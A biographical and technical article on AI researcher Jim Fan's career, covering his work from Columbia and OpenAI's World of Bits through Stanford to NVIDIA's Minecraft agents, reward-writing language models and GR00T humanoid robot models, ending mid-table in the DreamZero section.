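# Jim Fan: career and public work, from Columbia and Stanford to NVIDIA's GEAR lab

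## Education and early research: Columbia, OpenAI and Stanford, to 2021

Linxi "Jim" Fan is an artificial intelligence researcher at the chip company NVIDIA who works on AI systems that play video games and control robots. His title in 2026 is director and distinguished research scientist, according to RAISE Summit's *Jim Fan*, a conference biography. He and the roboticist Yuke Zhu lead the company's Generalist Embodied Agent Research group. Its mission, according to NVIDIA's *GEAR* page, is to build foundation models (large models trained on broad data) for agents in virtual and physical worlds.

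In AI, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Embodied AI studies agents that have a real or simulated body and learn by perceiving and acting. Before turning to embodied AI, Fan wrote his first papers on speech recognition and image classification, and his first agent worked in a web browser. He began working with robots only during his doctorate.

### Columbia and the first internships

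Fan studied computer science at Columbia University and graduated in 2016 as valedictorian of its engineering school. The valedictorian receives the school's Illig Medal and speaks at the graduation ceremony (Farmer, *Top of Their Class*, April 2016). Columbia Engineering's *Congrats, Class of 2016!* (2016) quotes a line from Fan's speech.

For his senior design project he built Laminar, a C++ framework for training and running neural networks. The name is a recursive acronym for "Laminar Accelerated and Minimalistic Neural Architecture". He told Farmer that Bjarne Stroustrup, the inventor of C++ and then a visiting professor at Columbia, had convinced him that a software library could be both efficient and beautiful. His interest in infrastructure, meaning software that lets other people run experiments, continued in his doctoral work.

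Fan also credited Michael Collins, of Columbia's natural language processing laboratory, with guiding his first co-authored conference paper, which he regarded as the start of his research career. He did not give its title. The most likely candidate is *A Comparison between Deep Neural Nets and Kernel Acoustic Models* (Lu, Guo et al., 2016), which Collins co-wrote and which appeared at a signal-processing conference.

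In that project, the group tested whether kernel methods could seriously rival neural networks in speech recognition. A kernel method classifies a new example by its similarity to the training examples, as measured by a function called the kernel. The exact computation grows with the square of the number of training examples, which makes it impractical for millions of them. The group therefore approximated the kernel with random features, a method already present in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods* (Lu, May and colleagues, 2014). Each input x becomes a list of D numbers of the form √(2/D)·cos(ω·x + b), with ω and b drawn at random, and the inner product of two such lists approximates the kernel's value for the two inputs. An ordinary linear classifier can then learn from the lists.

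In 2014 the group reported that kernel models built this way matched well-engineered neural networks on image and speech problems. The 2016 paper qualified that claim. On recordings of broadcast news, the two kinds of model were about equally good at labelling short slices of sound, but the kernel model got 18.6% of words wrong in the finished transcripts, compared with 16.6% for the best neural network. Lu and colleagues traced the difference to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over the possible labels, which was lower for the networks. When they chose models by a score that included entropy, the error rates fell to 17.5% for the kernel model and 16.1% for the network. Fan is seventh of eleven authors on both papers and is not among those credited with equal first or second authorship, so his share in the work was probably modest.

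Fan did five research internships, at NVIDIA, Google Cloud AI, OpenAI, Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab and the Mila institute in Quebec. NVIDIA's *Linxi "Jim" Fan* lists them without dates, but publications help to date most of them. During the Baidu internship he presumably did his work on Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin that the bibliography *Linxi Fan* lists under 2015.

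Fan's work at Mila appears in *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture* (Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues, 2015), on which he is second of five authors and the Montreal professors Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio are the last two. The Ladder Network was a recent and successful design for semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training examples carry labels, but it was unclear which of its many interlocking parts made it effective. Pezeshki and colleagues removed or replaced the parts one at a time. The lateral connections mattered most when labels were scarce. As labels became plentiful, most of the benefit came from the noise injected at each layer. They also improved one component, and the resulting network misread only 1.0% of the handwritten digits in a standard test after training with 100 labelled examples.

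### OpenAI and World of Bits

In a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab*, Fan recalled that he had a place at Stanford for the autumn of 2016 and nothing to do that summer. Friends told him about a new start-up, OpenAI, where his mentors were Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever.

Fan describes himself as OpenAI's first intern, and the interviewer introduced him in much the same way. OpenAI's announcement from that spring, *Team++*, neither confirms nor contradicts this. It lists Fan among seven people joining for the summer, in alphabetical order and without start dates. The others include several doctoral students and a professor. Fan may well have been the first to start, but the claim rests on his own account.

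The summer's project was World of Bits. Its premise was that people do nearly everything on a computer by looking at a screen and using a keyboard and mouse. An agent that mastered this interface could in principle answer e-mail, play games or book travel without special software for each. Fan has called the project his first attempt at artificial general intelligence. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) came out the following year. Fan is third of its five authors, listed under his Stanford affiliation.

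At each step the agent receives the pixels of the screen and the text of the page, and it puts out a low-level event: a mouse movement, a click or a key press. The learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does next is its policy. To train and test such policies the researchers put together three sets of tasks:

- MiniWoB, 100 small web tasks made for the purpose.
- FormWoB, which has the agent fill in forms on flight-booking websites.
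- QAWoB, in which crowdworkers wrote questions and then demonstrated, with keyboard and mouse, how to find the answers on real websites.

Real websites are hard to experiment on because they change from one day to the next, so two runs of an experiment may not use the same page. Shi and colleagues therefore stored the web traffic and replayed it, which gave them a fixed offline approximation of each site. These copies could contain only what someone had recorded.

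The agent first learned to copy recorded human demonstrations (behavior cloning), then learned by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). Without cloning, an agent clicking at random would hardly ever complete a booking form, so it would get almost no reward to learn from. Cloning lets it succeed now and then, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

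The paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". With human performance set at 100%, random actions scored 20.8% across the MiniWoB tasks, behavior cloning alone 24.8%, and cloning followed by reinforcement learning 34.8%. Imitating people therefore added only four points over random actions, and reinforcement learning added another ten. On flight booking, the agents reached 20 to 30% of human performance on queries they had trained on and 16% on new ones, so part of what they had learned was specific to the training queries.

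Fan explained in the Sequoia Capital interview that reinforcement learning worked on the particular tasks the team designed but did not carry over to others. Nobody could give the agent an arbitrary instruction in plain language and expect it to comply. Large language models did not exist in 2016, he pointed out, and neither did transformers, the neural-network design those models use. An agent that started from nothing had to learn the meaning of words like "departure" from clicks and rewards alone.

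OpenAI returned to the idea behind World of Bits with its ChatGPT agent, released in 2025. Casey Chu of the development team said that the codename for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2", as The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reported. The training method was fundamentally different. OpenAI started with a large pretrained model and applied reinforcement learning only once the model could complete tasks at a basic level. It then let the agent experiment with its tools across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and graded the outcome, so the team did not have to collect a human demonstration for every click. Chu guessed that the compute had grown roughly 100,000-fold.

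The Decoder concludes that the missing advance was scale, not a new algorithm. Chu's remark supports that, but Fan's account supports it less well, since the transformer was a new invention that arrived after his summer at OpenAI. Either way, the 2017 paper had the right interface but lacked a model that could read. The goal and the way of posing the problem carried over from that project to the later one. Fan had long since moved to NVIDIA by then, but he can claim some credit for both as one of the paper's five authors.

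### Stanford and the turn to embodied AI

From 2016 to 2021 Fan was at Stanford in the Vision Lab of Fei-Fei Li, who had founded ImageNet, the image collection that helped transform computer vision. He says that during those years the whole lab moved from static vision, which is recognising what an image or video shows, towards embodied vision. In embodied vision, an agent learns to perceive while acting in an interactive environment.

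Fan says he learned research taste from Li. He considers finding the problems that deserve solving much harder than solving them, and sees his own move to embodied AI under Li as a good choice of problem. He said this in 2024, when robotics was again attracting money and attention, so his account includes some hindsight, but his 2021 dissertation was already devoted entirely to a plan for robots.

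Fan's dissertation, *Training and deploying visual agents at scale* (2021), which Li supervised, addresses two obstacles. Learning takes enormous amounts of experience, which is slow and costly to gather on physical robots. Mobile robots also have to react quickly with only a small onboard computer, which rules out the largest vision models. Fan's approach was to train in simulation and then run a light model on the robot. Differences between simulated and real physics and images, known as the sim-to-real gap, can make a policy trained in simulation fail in reality.

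The work has four parts: a distributed framework for reinforcement learning, a home simulator, a method for handling unfamiliar visual conditions, and a family of lightweight video models. The abstract does not name the underlying papers, but by subject and date they correspond to SURREAL, iGibson, SECANT and RubiksNet.

#### SURREAL: many simulations at once

Running many copies of a simulation in parallel can speed up reinforcement learning. Several groups had shown this by 2018, but they used computing clusters and in-house software that outsiders could not easily rebuild, so few could check the results. *SURREAL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) provided an open-source framework and a set of robot-manipulation tasks for comparing methods. Fan shared first authorship with Yuke Zhu, then also a doctoral student at Stanford, on this paper and on a longer description, *SURREAL-System* (Fan,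 Zhu and colleagues, 2019).

The system has four layers. The lowest sets up machines with a cloud provider and hides the differences between providers. The second launches the many programs that make up an experiment, on a laptop or a full cluster, and shuts down idle machines. The third moves data between the programs. The top layer contains the learning algorithms, and people can write them without knowing much about the other layers.

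In the main arrangement a large number of actors each run a copy of the simulation and send their experience to a buffer. A learner draws on the buffer to improve the policy, and a parameter server sends the improved version back to the actors. The algorithm the group tested most, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the policy to increase

E[ (π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A − λ · KL(π_old | π_new) ]

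Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and A measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The first term makes good actions more likely. The second is a penalty on how far the new policy departs from the old one, and the system adjusts its weight λ during training. Without this penalty, one unlucky batch of experience can ruin a policy that was working.

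Fan and colleagues found that the system gathered experience at a rate almost proportional to the number of actors. With 1,024 actors, it partially solved even the hardest robot tasks in the set, on which it had failed with fewer. The more lasting contribution is probably the infrastructure, which any laboratory with a cloud account could copy.

#### iGibson: a house to practise in

The simulator in the second part of the dissertation is meant to be visually realistic and ecologically valid, meaning that its tasks and surroundings should resemble those a robot would meet in a real home. The bibliography *Linxi Fan* lists it as iGibson, a simulation environment for interactive tasks in large realistic scenes, published first as a preprint in 2020 and then at a robotics conference in 2021. Fan contributed to it but was not the first author. Almost immediately, he used twenty of its rooms, which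 differ in layout and decoration, to test whether an agent that had learned to find objects in some rooms could find them in others.

#### SECANT: learning first, then toughening

The third part, *SECANT* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021), includes that test. Fan did this work as an intern at NVIDIA. Zhu, by then at the University of Texas at Austin and NVIDIA, was again a co-author, as was Li.

An agent that learns from images tends to rely on irrelevant details, so a policy that worked well may fail when the colour of the table or the weather outside changes. In image classification, the usual remedy is to distort the training images heavily so that the model cannot depend on such details. In reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training is fragile, and strong distortion can prevent the agent from learning. Researchers had therefore used milder changes, such as random cropping, which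 offer less protection.

SECANT separates the two jobs. First an expert network learns the task by reinforcement learning, with nothing harsher than cropping. It becomes good at the task in its original surroundings and remains brittle outside them. Then a student network learns to copy the expert under worse conditions. The expert looks at a clean image o and picks an action. The student gets the same image after a strong distortion f, which may add noise or blend in another picture, and has to produce the same action. Training reduces the difference between the two outputs:

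‖π_student(f(o)) − π_expert(o)‖

This is behavior cloning with a machine as the demonstrator. In standard behavior cloning, a policy trained only on good demonstrations does not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. This method avoids that problem because the student acts during training and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the student reaches.

SECANT beat the best earlier method in 14 of 15 altered settings of a standard set of simulated control tasks, by 26.5% on average, and the other setting was close to a tie. A simulated cheetah that had to run in randomly changed colours scored 582 points, against 309 for the next-best method and 133 for plain reinforcement learning. The average gains were 15.8% in the iGibson rooms, 47.7% for driving in unfamiliar weather and 337.8% for robot manipulation, though a gain that large usually means the earlier methods scored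 very low. On the cheetah task, a mixture of distortions did far better than any single one the group tried.

In his dissertation, Fan presents SECANT as a way to help transfer policies from simulation to the real world. The experiments support this only indirectly, because Fan and colleagues trained and tested only in simulators. They showed that a policy can still work when its surroundings look different from anything in its training. Moving to a real robot involves such a change in appearance, but it also involves different physics, which SECANT does not address.

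#### RubiksNet: video on a small computer

The last part concerns the onboard computer. To understand a video, a network has to relate the content of one frame to the next. The standard method applies three-dimensional filters over height, width and time, which takes a lot of arithmetic. RubiksNet, which Fan and others presented at a European computer vision conference in 2020, instead uses shifts. A shift moves values in the network's internal representation to a neighbouring position in space or time. This takes almost no arithmetic, and layers that need little computation can then combine the values brought together. The network learns how far and in which direction to shift the values during training, so a designer doesn't have to set this by hand.

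Fan joined NVIDIA after his doctorate. By his own account, his work there on embodied AI continues from his thesis.

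## First years at NVIDIA: Minecraft agents and language models that write code

Fan joined NVIDIA in 2021 and spent his first years there mostly on agents in simulated worlds. He tried to give these agents knowledge that people had already put online, first through narrated video and then through large language models, unlike the earlier agents in World of Bits, which had started with no prior knowledge.

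Fan was first author of MineDojo, the earliest of these papers. VIMA, Voyager and Eureka had NVIDIA interns as first authors, and Fan was one of two senior advisers. One of the interns, Guanzhi Wang, led Voyager and worked on the other three. In a Caltech dissertation, *Building Foundation Agents with Internet Knowledge and Large Language Models*, Wang (2026) thanks Fan for "often functioning as a co-advisor".

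### MineDojo: a reward learned from YouTube

In his Stanford CS25 lecture, *Generalist Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Fan recalled sitting in a Columbia class in spring 2016, watching the program AlphaGo beat a human champion at Go. After the excitement faded, he realized that AlphaGo could do only one thing. He argued that the complexity of an agent's environment limits what it can learn, so he wanted an environment something like a crude copy of the Earth that could still run on a lab's computers.

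Minecraft came close. Players explore a world of blocks, gather materials, make tools and build whatever they like, with no score to maximise and no fixed story. The game has more than 100 million active players, many of whom film and narrate their play. Fan also admitted to a personal motive. He had never managed to beat the game's final boss, the Ender Dragon, and wanted his AI to do it for him.

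In *MineDojo* (2022), Fan, Wang and colleagues released a Minecraft simulator with more than 3,000 tasks. A program can check success on 1,581 of them, such as surviving for a set number of days, crafting a tool or killing a monster. The other 1,560 are creative tasks that a program can't check this way, such as "race by riding a pig". The team wrote 216 of these, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

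The accompanying data came from three places:

- YouTube: more than 730,000 narrated videos, with a total length of 33 years and 2.2 billion words of transcript.
- The Minecraft wiki: 6,735 pages of recipes, tables and guides.
- Reddit: more than 340,000 posts and 6.6 million comments.

Only the videos went into training. The team offered the wiki and Reddit material to other researchers as something to build on.

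The videos solved a practical problem. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, the code or formula that scores how well an agent is doing a task. Nobody could write one by hand for thousands of tasks, and for "build a house" it is hard to say what the code should check. Fan and his co-authors trained a model called MineCLIP to do the scoring. It learned from 640,000 pairs, each a 16-second clip and the words spoken during it. One network turns the words into a list of numbers, and another does the same for 16 frames of video. Training raises the similarity s between a clip V and its own words G, relative to the other words G′ in the batch, by lowering

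−log [ exp(s(V, G)/τ) / Σ exp(s(V, G′)/τ) ]

where τ is a constant and the sum includes the matching pair. Afterwards s measures how well any clip fits any description. To train an agent to shear a sheep, the researchers compared its latest 16 frames with the instruction and used the score as the reward. The agent therefore earned more when its screen resembled what YouTubers had shown while talking about shearing sheep. On tasks with a checkable outcome it also received a reward for succeeding.

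The results were mixed. With the MineCLIP reward, agents successfully hunted a cow in 83.5% of attempts, against 48.3% with a hand-written reward. The two rewards performed similarly on milking cows and on fighting zombies and spiders, but the hand-written one was much better for shearing sheep, at 52.3% against 12.1%. Fan and colleagues called the two kinds of reward comparable because a statistical test on eight tasks showed no significant difference. But the test was very unlikely to detect one with so few tasks and such wide variation between training runs. Still, a single model with no task-specific engineering came close to hand-written code, or beat it, on half the tasks.

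The team also tested four creative tasks, including finding the ocean and digging a hole. MineCLIP provided the only reward and was also used to measure success, which is a reason for caution, although its assessments agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 recordings per task. All four tasks were far simpler than building a house. Fan told the Stanford CS25 audience that the method suited only short tasks of roughly 100 to 500 steps, because MineCLIP had learned from clips a few seconds long and could not plan.

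MineDojo won one of two Outstanding Datasets and Benchmarks Paper awards at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*). Fan's NVIDIA profile shortens this to "Outstanding Paper Award", but the category is separate from the main-track awards. The prize suits the project, since the tasks and data were probably a larger contribution than the agent.

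NitroGen (2026), with Wang as a co-first author and Fan as the last author, also used gameplay video. According to Wang, it learned from 40,000 hours of video across more than 1,000 games. The team chose videos that show the player's controller on screen, so the model could copy the button presses directly and did not need a learned reward.

### VIMA: instructions that mix words and pictures

*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) let users instruct a simulated robot arm with prompts that combined text and images. A user could write "put" followed by a picture of an object, define an invented word with a picture, or supply video frames of a movement to imitate. The researchers built 17 types of tabletop task and generated 650,000 demonstrations with scripts that had access to the exact position of every object. VIMA learned from these by behavior cloning. On the hardest test, which used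 types of task absent from training, its success rate was up to 2.9 times that of alternative designs trained on the same data. Its actions were ready-made skills such as "pick and place", so it did not have to learn fine motor control. Yunfan Jiang led the work, with Fan and Yuke Zhu as equal advisers. *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* (2023) based its robot policy on VIMA's.

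### Voyager: skills stored as code

Fan said in the Stanford lecture that an agent that kept exploring and making discoveries by itself had seemed out of reach in 2022. GPT-4, the OpenAI language model released in March 2023, changed his mind because it was so good at writing code. Two months later, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presented a Minecraft agent built on GPT-4. Fan and Anima Anandkumar, of NVIDIA and Caltech, advised the project equally. Voyager stored what it learned as code, and the team never retrained GPT-4.

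At the start of each cycle, GPT-4 receives a text description of the agent's inventory, health and position, the blocks and creatures nearby, and the tasks the agent has completed or failed. The prompt also includes a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible without attempting anything too hard yet. GPT-4 then proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel.

Next, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function uses Mineflayer, a programming interface made by Minecraft enthusiasts for controlling a character through commands. The first version often fails. Sometimes a game message shows that an ingredient is missing, such as two more sticks for a shovel, and sometimes the code produces an error. This feedback goes into the next prompt, and GPT-4 repairs the code. In one case, GPT-4's code tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft,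 and after the error message GPT-4 rewrote the function to make a wooden axe.

A second GPT-4 prompt checks whether the task is complete. In one of Fan's examples, the task was to kill three sheep but the inventory held only two pieces of wool, so GPT-4 answered that one sheep remained. If the task is still incomplete after four rounds of coding, Voyager moves on to another and may come back later.

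Once a function passes the check, Voyager saves it in a skill library under a short description in English. For each new task, it retrieves the five functions whose descriptions fit best. New code can call these functions, so complicated skills can build on simpler ones and the agent does not have to work out the same procedure twice.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three earlier methods for running a language model as an agent. Within 160 prompting iterations (rounds of querying the model), Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods, and traveled 2.3 times as far. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool. The table gives the average number of iterations AutoGPT and Voyager needed to reach each level of tools.

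| Tool level | AutoGPT | Voyager | Voyager's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 | 6 | 15.3 times faster |
| Stone | 94 | 11 | 8.5 times faster |
| Iron | 135 | 21 | 6.4 times faster |
| Diamond | never reached | 102, in one run of three | – |

The paper's figure of "up to 15.3×" therefore applies only to the easiest level, and it measures model queries, not playing time. The ratios are also rough, because each method was run only three times and AutoGPT's results varied widely. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt the competing methods to Minecraft, since these were developed for text-only tasks. Even so, the gap is too large to be due to these problems alone.

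In further experiments, choosing tasks at random cut the number of items Voyager found by 93%, and removing the completion check cut it by 73%. The skill library made almost no difference for wooden and stone tools, but no run reached diamond without it. The library also helped in a new world, where Voyager started with an empty inventory and crafted a golden sword in 18 iterations on average with its old library, compared with 30 without it.

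Voyager could not see the game. Mineflayer supplied the names and positions of nearby things as text and handled the detailed movements. This spared the agent two of the hardest problems in embodied AI, so Wang and colleagues did not compare it with agents that play from the screen's pixels. When Voyager built a house, people had to look at the result and describe the mistakes. Voyager also depended on GPT-4. It found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 cost 15 times as much and still sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. *VoyagerVision* (2025) later added visual input.

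### Eureka: a language model writes the reward

Voyager could rely on commands such as "craft". A robot hand has no command for twirling a pen, and it would be very hard to write out the joint movements as a program. In Eureka the language model writes only the reward function, and reinforcement learning finds the movements. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used the following loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions. It writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
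2. Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's physics simulator, trains a policy on each candidate. A separate score measures how well each policy does the actual task.
3. The best candidate goes back to GPT-4 with its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions.

One reward, for turning an object in a robot hand, ended up as

0.5 · rotation + 0.3 · distance − 0.2 · angular velocity

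The first term grows as the object approaches the right orientation, and the second grows as the fingertips get closer to the object. The third is a penalty related to how fast the object spins. Between versions, GPT-4 adjusted a constant in the first term, changed the form of the second and added the third. The detailed feedback helped with such changes because a single score doesn't show which part of a reward is failing. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the task score, performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

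The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% figure seems to count ties, because in the detailed results Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on all nine tasks of one benchmark and 15 of 20 on the other, for a total of 24 of 29.

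The comparison was also uneven. Eureka ran five rounds of 16 candidates and repeated the search five times, so it could try 400 rewards per task and choose among them using the same score that decided the comparison. The human rewards were the ones that came with the benchmarks. But the training settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. The results show that automated search can match or beat typical expert work, though not necessarily what an expert could do with 400 attempts.

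The best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then practised the sequence of positions in a spin. A policy trained on spinning from the start could not complete a single turn. Fan joked to Sequoia Capital that the hand was superhuman compared with him, since he had given up pen spinning in childhood. Yecheng Jason Ma, of the University of Pennsylvania, led the project during an internship at NVIDIA, and Fan and Anandkumar again advised equally.

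### DrEureka: a robot dog on a yoga ball

Eureka's policies worked only in simulation. When researchers ran a policy trained with plain Eureka on a real robot dog, the dog did not walk. A policy can score well in a simulator by overworking the motors or moving in ways that a real machine cannot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) extended the method to address this sim-to-real gap, which Fan had already worked on in his dissertation. Ma and William Liang, both at the University of Pennsylvania, shared first authorship, and Fan contributed as the sixth of eight authors.

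DrEureka relies on domain randomization, an established technique that varies the physics of the simulation during training. Fan explained it to Sequoia Capital using the example of 10,000 simulations in which gravity, friction and weight differ slightly. For an agent that can handle all of them, he said, the real world is just the 10,001st. This works only if the variations cover the conditions the robot will meet. If the ranges are too wide, the agent may learn badly or not at all, so engineers usually have to tune the ranges by hand.

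The yoga ball made a good test because it bends and bounces in ways the simulator could not reproduce accurately. GPT-4 first wrote a reward for staying on the ball, with instructions to keep the movements safe and smooth. The researchers trained a policy on this reward and tested it while changing one physical property at a time, to find the range over which it still worked. GPT-4 then used these ranges to choose which properties to vary and by how much. The team trained new policies under the varied physics and transferred them to the real robot dog without further training.

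In the laboratory, the robot dog stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds while loosely strapped to a person who could catch it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes, over grass and wooden bridges and even when someone kicked the ball. The outdoor run was a demonstration, so the laboratory average is the better guide to the robot's reliability.

Ma and colleagues also compared DrEureka with a design by human engineers on ordinary walking, and found that the dog walked 34% faster and 20% farther with DrEureka across several surfaces. Those figures are for the best of 16 policies. On the laboratory track, the average DrEureka policy reached 1.66 metres per second, against 1.32 for the human design, so the advantage did not depend entirely on choosing the best policy. But the method could not identify the best policy in simulation, so the team had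 to try all 16 on the robot. When the team left out the step that tested the physical ranges, 15 of 16 policies made the robot move in a jerky and dangerous way.

In DrEureka, people still did the work on the physical robot. Fan's group at NVIDIA has since moved on to coding agents that run real robots.

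## The GEAR lab and the GR00T robot models, 2024 to 2026

Fan founded the Generalist Embodied Agent Research group (GEAR) at NVIDIA in early 2024 with Yuke Zhu, his SURREAL co-author and now a professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Both lead the group, and NVIDIA does not assign them separate areas. Fan summarized the group's work to Sequoia Capital as "we generate actions".

In March 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced Project GR00T to build foundation models for humanoid robots, and GEAR made the project its main focus. Fan was a senior research scientist that year and later became director of AI. Yi (易, 2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, a Chinese article on NVIDIA and its robotics rivals, calls him the head of the company's robotics research. He usually appears as a senior adviser or project lead on GEAR's papers, as on Voyager and Eureka.

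### Three kinds of data

Language models learn from text that people have already written. There is no comparable record of the motor commands that make a robot hand pick up a cup, and Fan considered this shortage the main obstacle to a general robot model. In the Sequoia Capital interview he described three sources of data and argued for mixing them, because each has a serious flaw:

- Internet video is the most diverse. It shows how people handle objects and how the objects behave, but it contains no motor commands.
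- Simulation records every command and its result, and it can run 10,000 times faster than real time. But it suffers from the sim-to-real gap, and its scenes are less varied.
- Teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot while a computer records the commands, has no such gap. But it needs paid operators, and a robot can't collect more than 24 hours of data in a day.

Fan chose humanoids partly because homes, factories and tools are designed for the human body, so a good enough humanoid could in principle do any job a person can. He also reasoned that online videos mostly show people and rarely robot arms with grippers, so what a model learns from them should transfer most easily to a humanoid. Falling prices made the choice more practical. Fan recalled that a NASA humanoid of 2001 had cost more than $1.5 million, compared with about $30,000 for some recent machines.

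He also wanted to build a generalist model before any specialist ones. Language researchers once used separate systems for translation, coding and creative writing, until GPT-3 and ChatGPT replaced them with a single model. Versions of that model tuned for one task usually beat the old specialists. Fan expected the same in robotics, though he accepted that specialists would show results sooner. The analogy holds only if the data plan works, because language models could learn from the internet's text.

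The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, criticized this kind of plan in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argued that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which video does not record. If he is right, training on more video will not give robots that dexterity. The objection applies most to delicate finger work and less to picking up and moving objects, the tasks GEAR's robots did first.

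### GR00T N1: a slow module and a fast one

In 2024 Fan had not decided whether one model should handle both planning and movement. A robot might need to make about one planning decision per second, but a hand holding a cup makes tiny corrections perhaps 1,000 times per second. The first GR00T model uses two modules, which the team trained together.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs motor commands. The model has two modules. The slow module, a ready-made vision-language model, interprets the images and the instruction ten times a second. The fast module generates movements at 120 steps a second, using the slow module's internal representation rather than its text output.

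The fast module learns by a method called flow matching. During training, the researchers mix a recorded action A with random noise ε:

A_τ = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean action). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action. On the robot, it starts from noise and takes four steps in the predicted directions to produce the next 16 motor commands.

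The training data followed Fan's three-part plan. Human video has no motor commands, so the team trained another network to compress the change between two frames into a short code, which stood in for an action. In 11 hours, a simulator turned a small set of human demonstrations into 780,000 new ones, equivalent to 6,500 hours of work. The team had only 88 hours of its own teleoperation data, and used video generators to make another 827 hours of robot footage from it.

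The researchers tested GR00T N1 on a GR-1 humanoid robot, made by Fourier, with 13 tabletop tasks such as putting objects in a drawer or pouring screws into a bin. Most tasks had only ten trials. After further training on demonstrations of these tasks, GR00T N1 had an average success score of 76.8%. Diffusion Policy, an established method that learned only from the task demonstrations, scored 46.4%. With a tenth of the demonstrations, GR00T N1 scored 42.6% and Diffusion Policy 10.2%. The scores include partial credit, so they overstate how often the robot completed a task.

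The comparison shows that broad pretraining helped, but it gives little evidence about which data mattered most. In a separate test on eight of the real tasks, adding generated video to the final round of training raised the success rate by 5.8 percentage points. The final round also cost the robot a skill it had after pretraining, which was picking up an apple with its left hand and passing it to its right. It lost this skill because every new demonstration used only the right hand.

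Fan and Zhu are listed as the project's research leads, separately from the people who trained the model and ran the robots. *GR00T N1* describes a model limited mainly to short tabletop tasks.

### DreamGen: training on imagined video

Fan had told Sequoia Capital that video generators excited him because they could become simulators that learn physics from data. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used video generators to produce training data for robots. Fan, Zhu and NVIDIA's Scott Reed were its three equal advisers.

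The team first tuned a video generator on footage of the target robot so that it learned how the robot moves. Given a starting image and an instruction, the generator then produced a video of the robot carrying out the task. Another model used pairs of frames to estimate the motor commands that would have produced the movement between them. Finally, the team trained a robot policy on the videos and the estimated commands.

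One test used 2,884 recordings of the GR-1 humanoid, all showing it picking things up and putting them down. The video generator could still produce plausible footage of the robot watering flowers or using a vacuum cleaner. Jang and colleagues generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviors and trained GR00T N1 on these alone. Its average score rose from 11.2% to 43.2%. In rooms absent from the training data, it rose from zero to 28.5%.

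Results varied a lot between tasks, with the robot scoring 95% on watering flowers but only 10% on closing a lunchbox. As with GR00T N1, the scoring gave partial credit, including half a point for picking up the bottle in a pouring task, which explains how a robot that had learned only to pick and place could score above zero. People still had to photograph new starting scenes and think of the instructions, but they did not have to demonstrate the new behaviors.

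### DreamZero and the case for world action models

DreamGen used its video generator only to prepare training data, whereas DreamZero used one as the robot's policy. Ye, Ge and colleagues call this kind of system a world action model (WAM) in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). Fan was one of DreamZero's four project leads, along with Zhu, Seonghyeon Ye and Joel Jang.

They argue that a VLA's vision-language model, trained on still images and text before any robot data, can recognize a shoelace but has learned little about how it moves when someone pulls it. Fan had illustrated the problem in 2024 with the verb "open", which calls for different movements with a door, a window and a bottle. A video generator has trained on videos of many such movements and could supply some of the missing knowledge.

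DreamZero takes in present and recent camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions. It puts out 1.6 seconds of predicted video together with the motor commands for the same period. In simplified form, the model learns

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) · p(actions | past, video)

The model therefore has to predict both what the cameras will record during the task and which movements would produce that view. One network learns to do both through flow matching. After each set of movements, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so prediction errors don't build up in the video.

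The researchers trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 real places, including homes and supermarkets. They then tested it in new surroundings with new objects on AgiBot G1 robots, which have two arms with grippers and a mobile base. They compared it with two leading VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Both had trained on thousands of hours of robot data before training on the same 500 hours.

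| Test, 80 attempts per model | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of task present in training | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Ten kinds of task absent from training | 39.5% | 16.3% |

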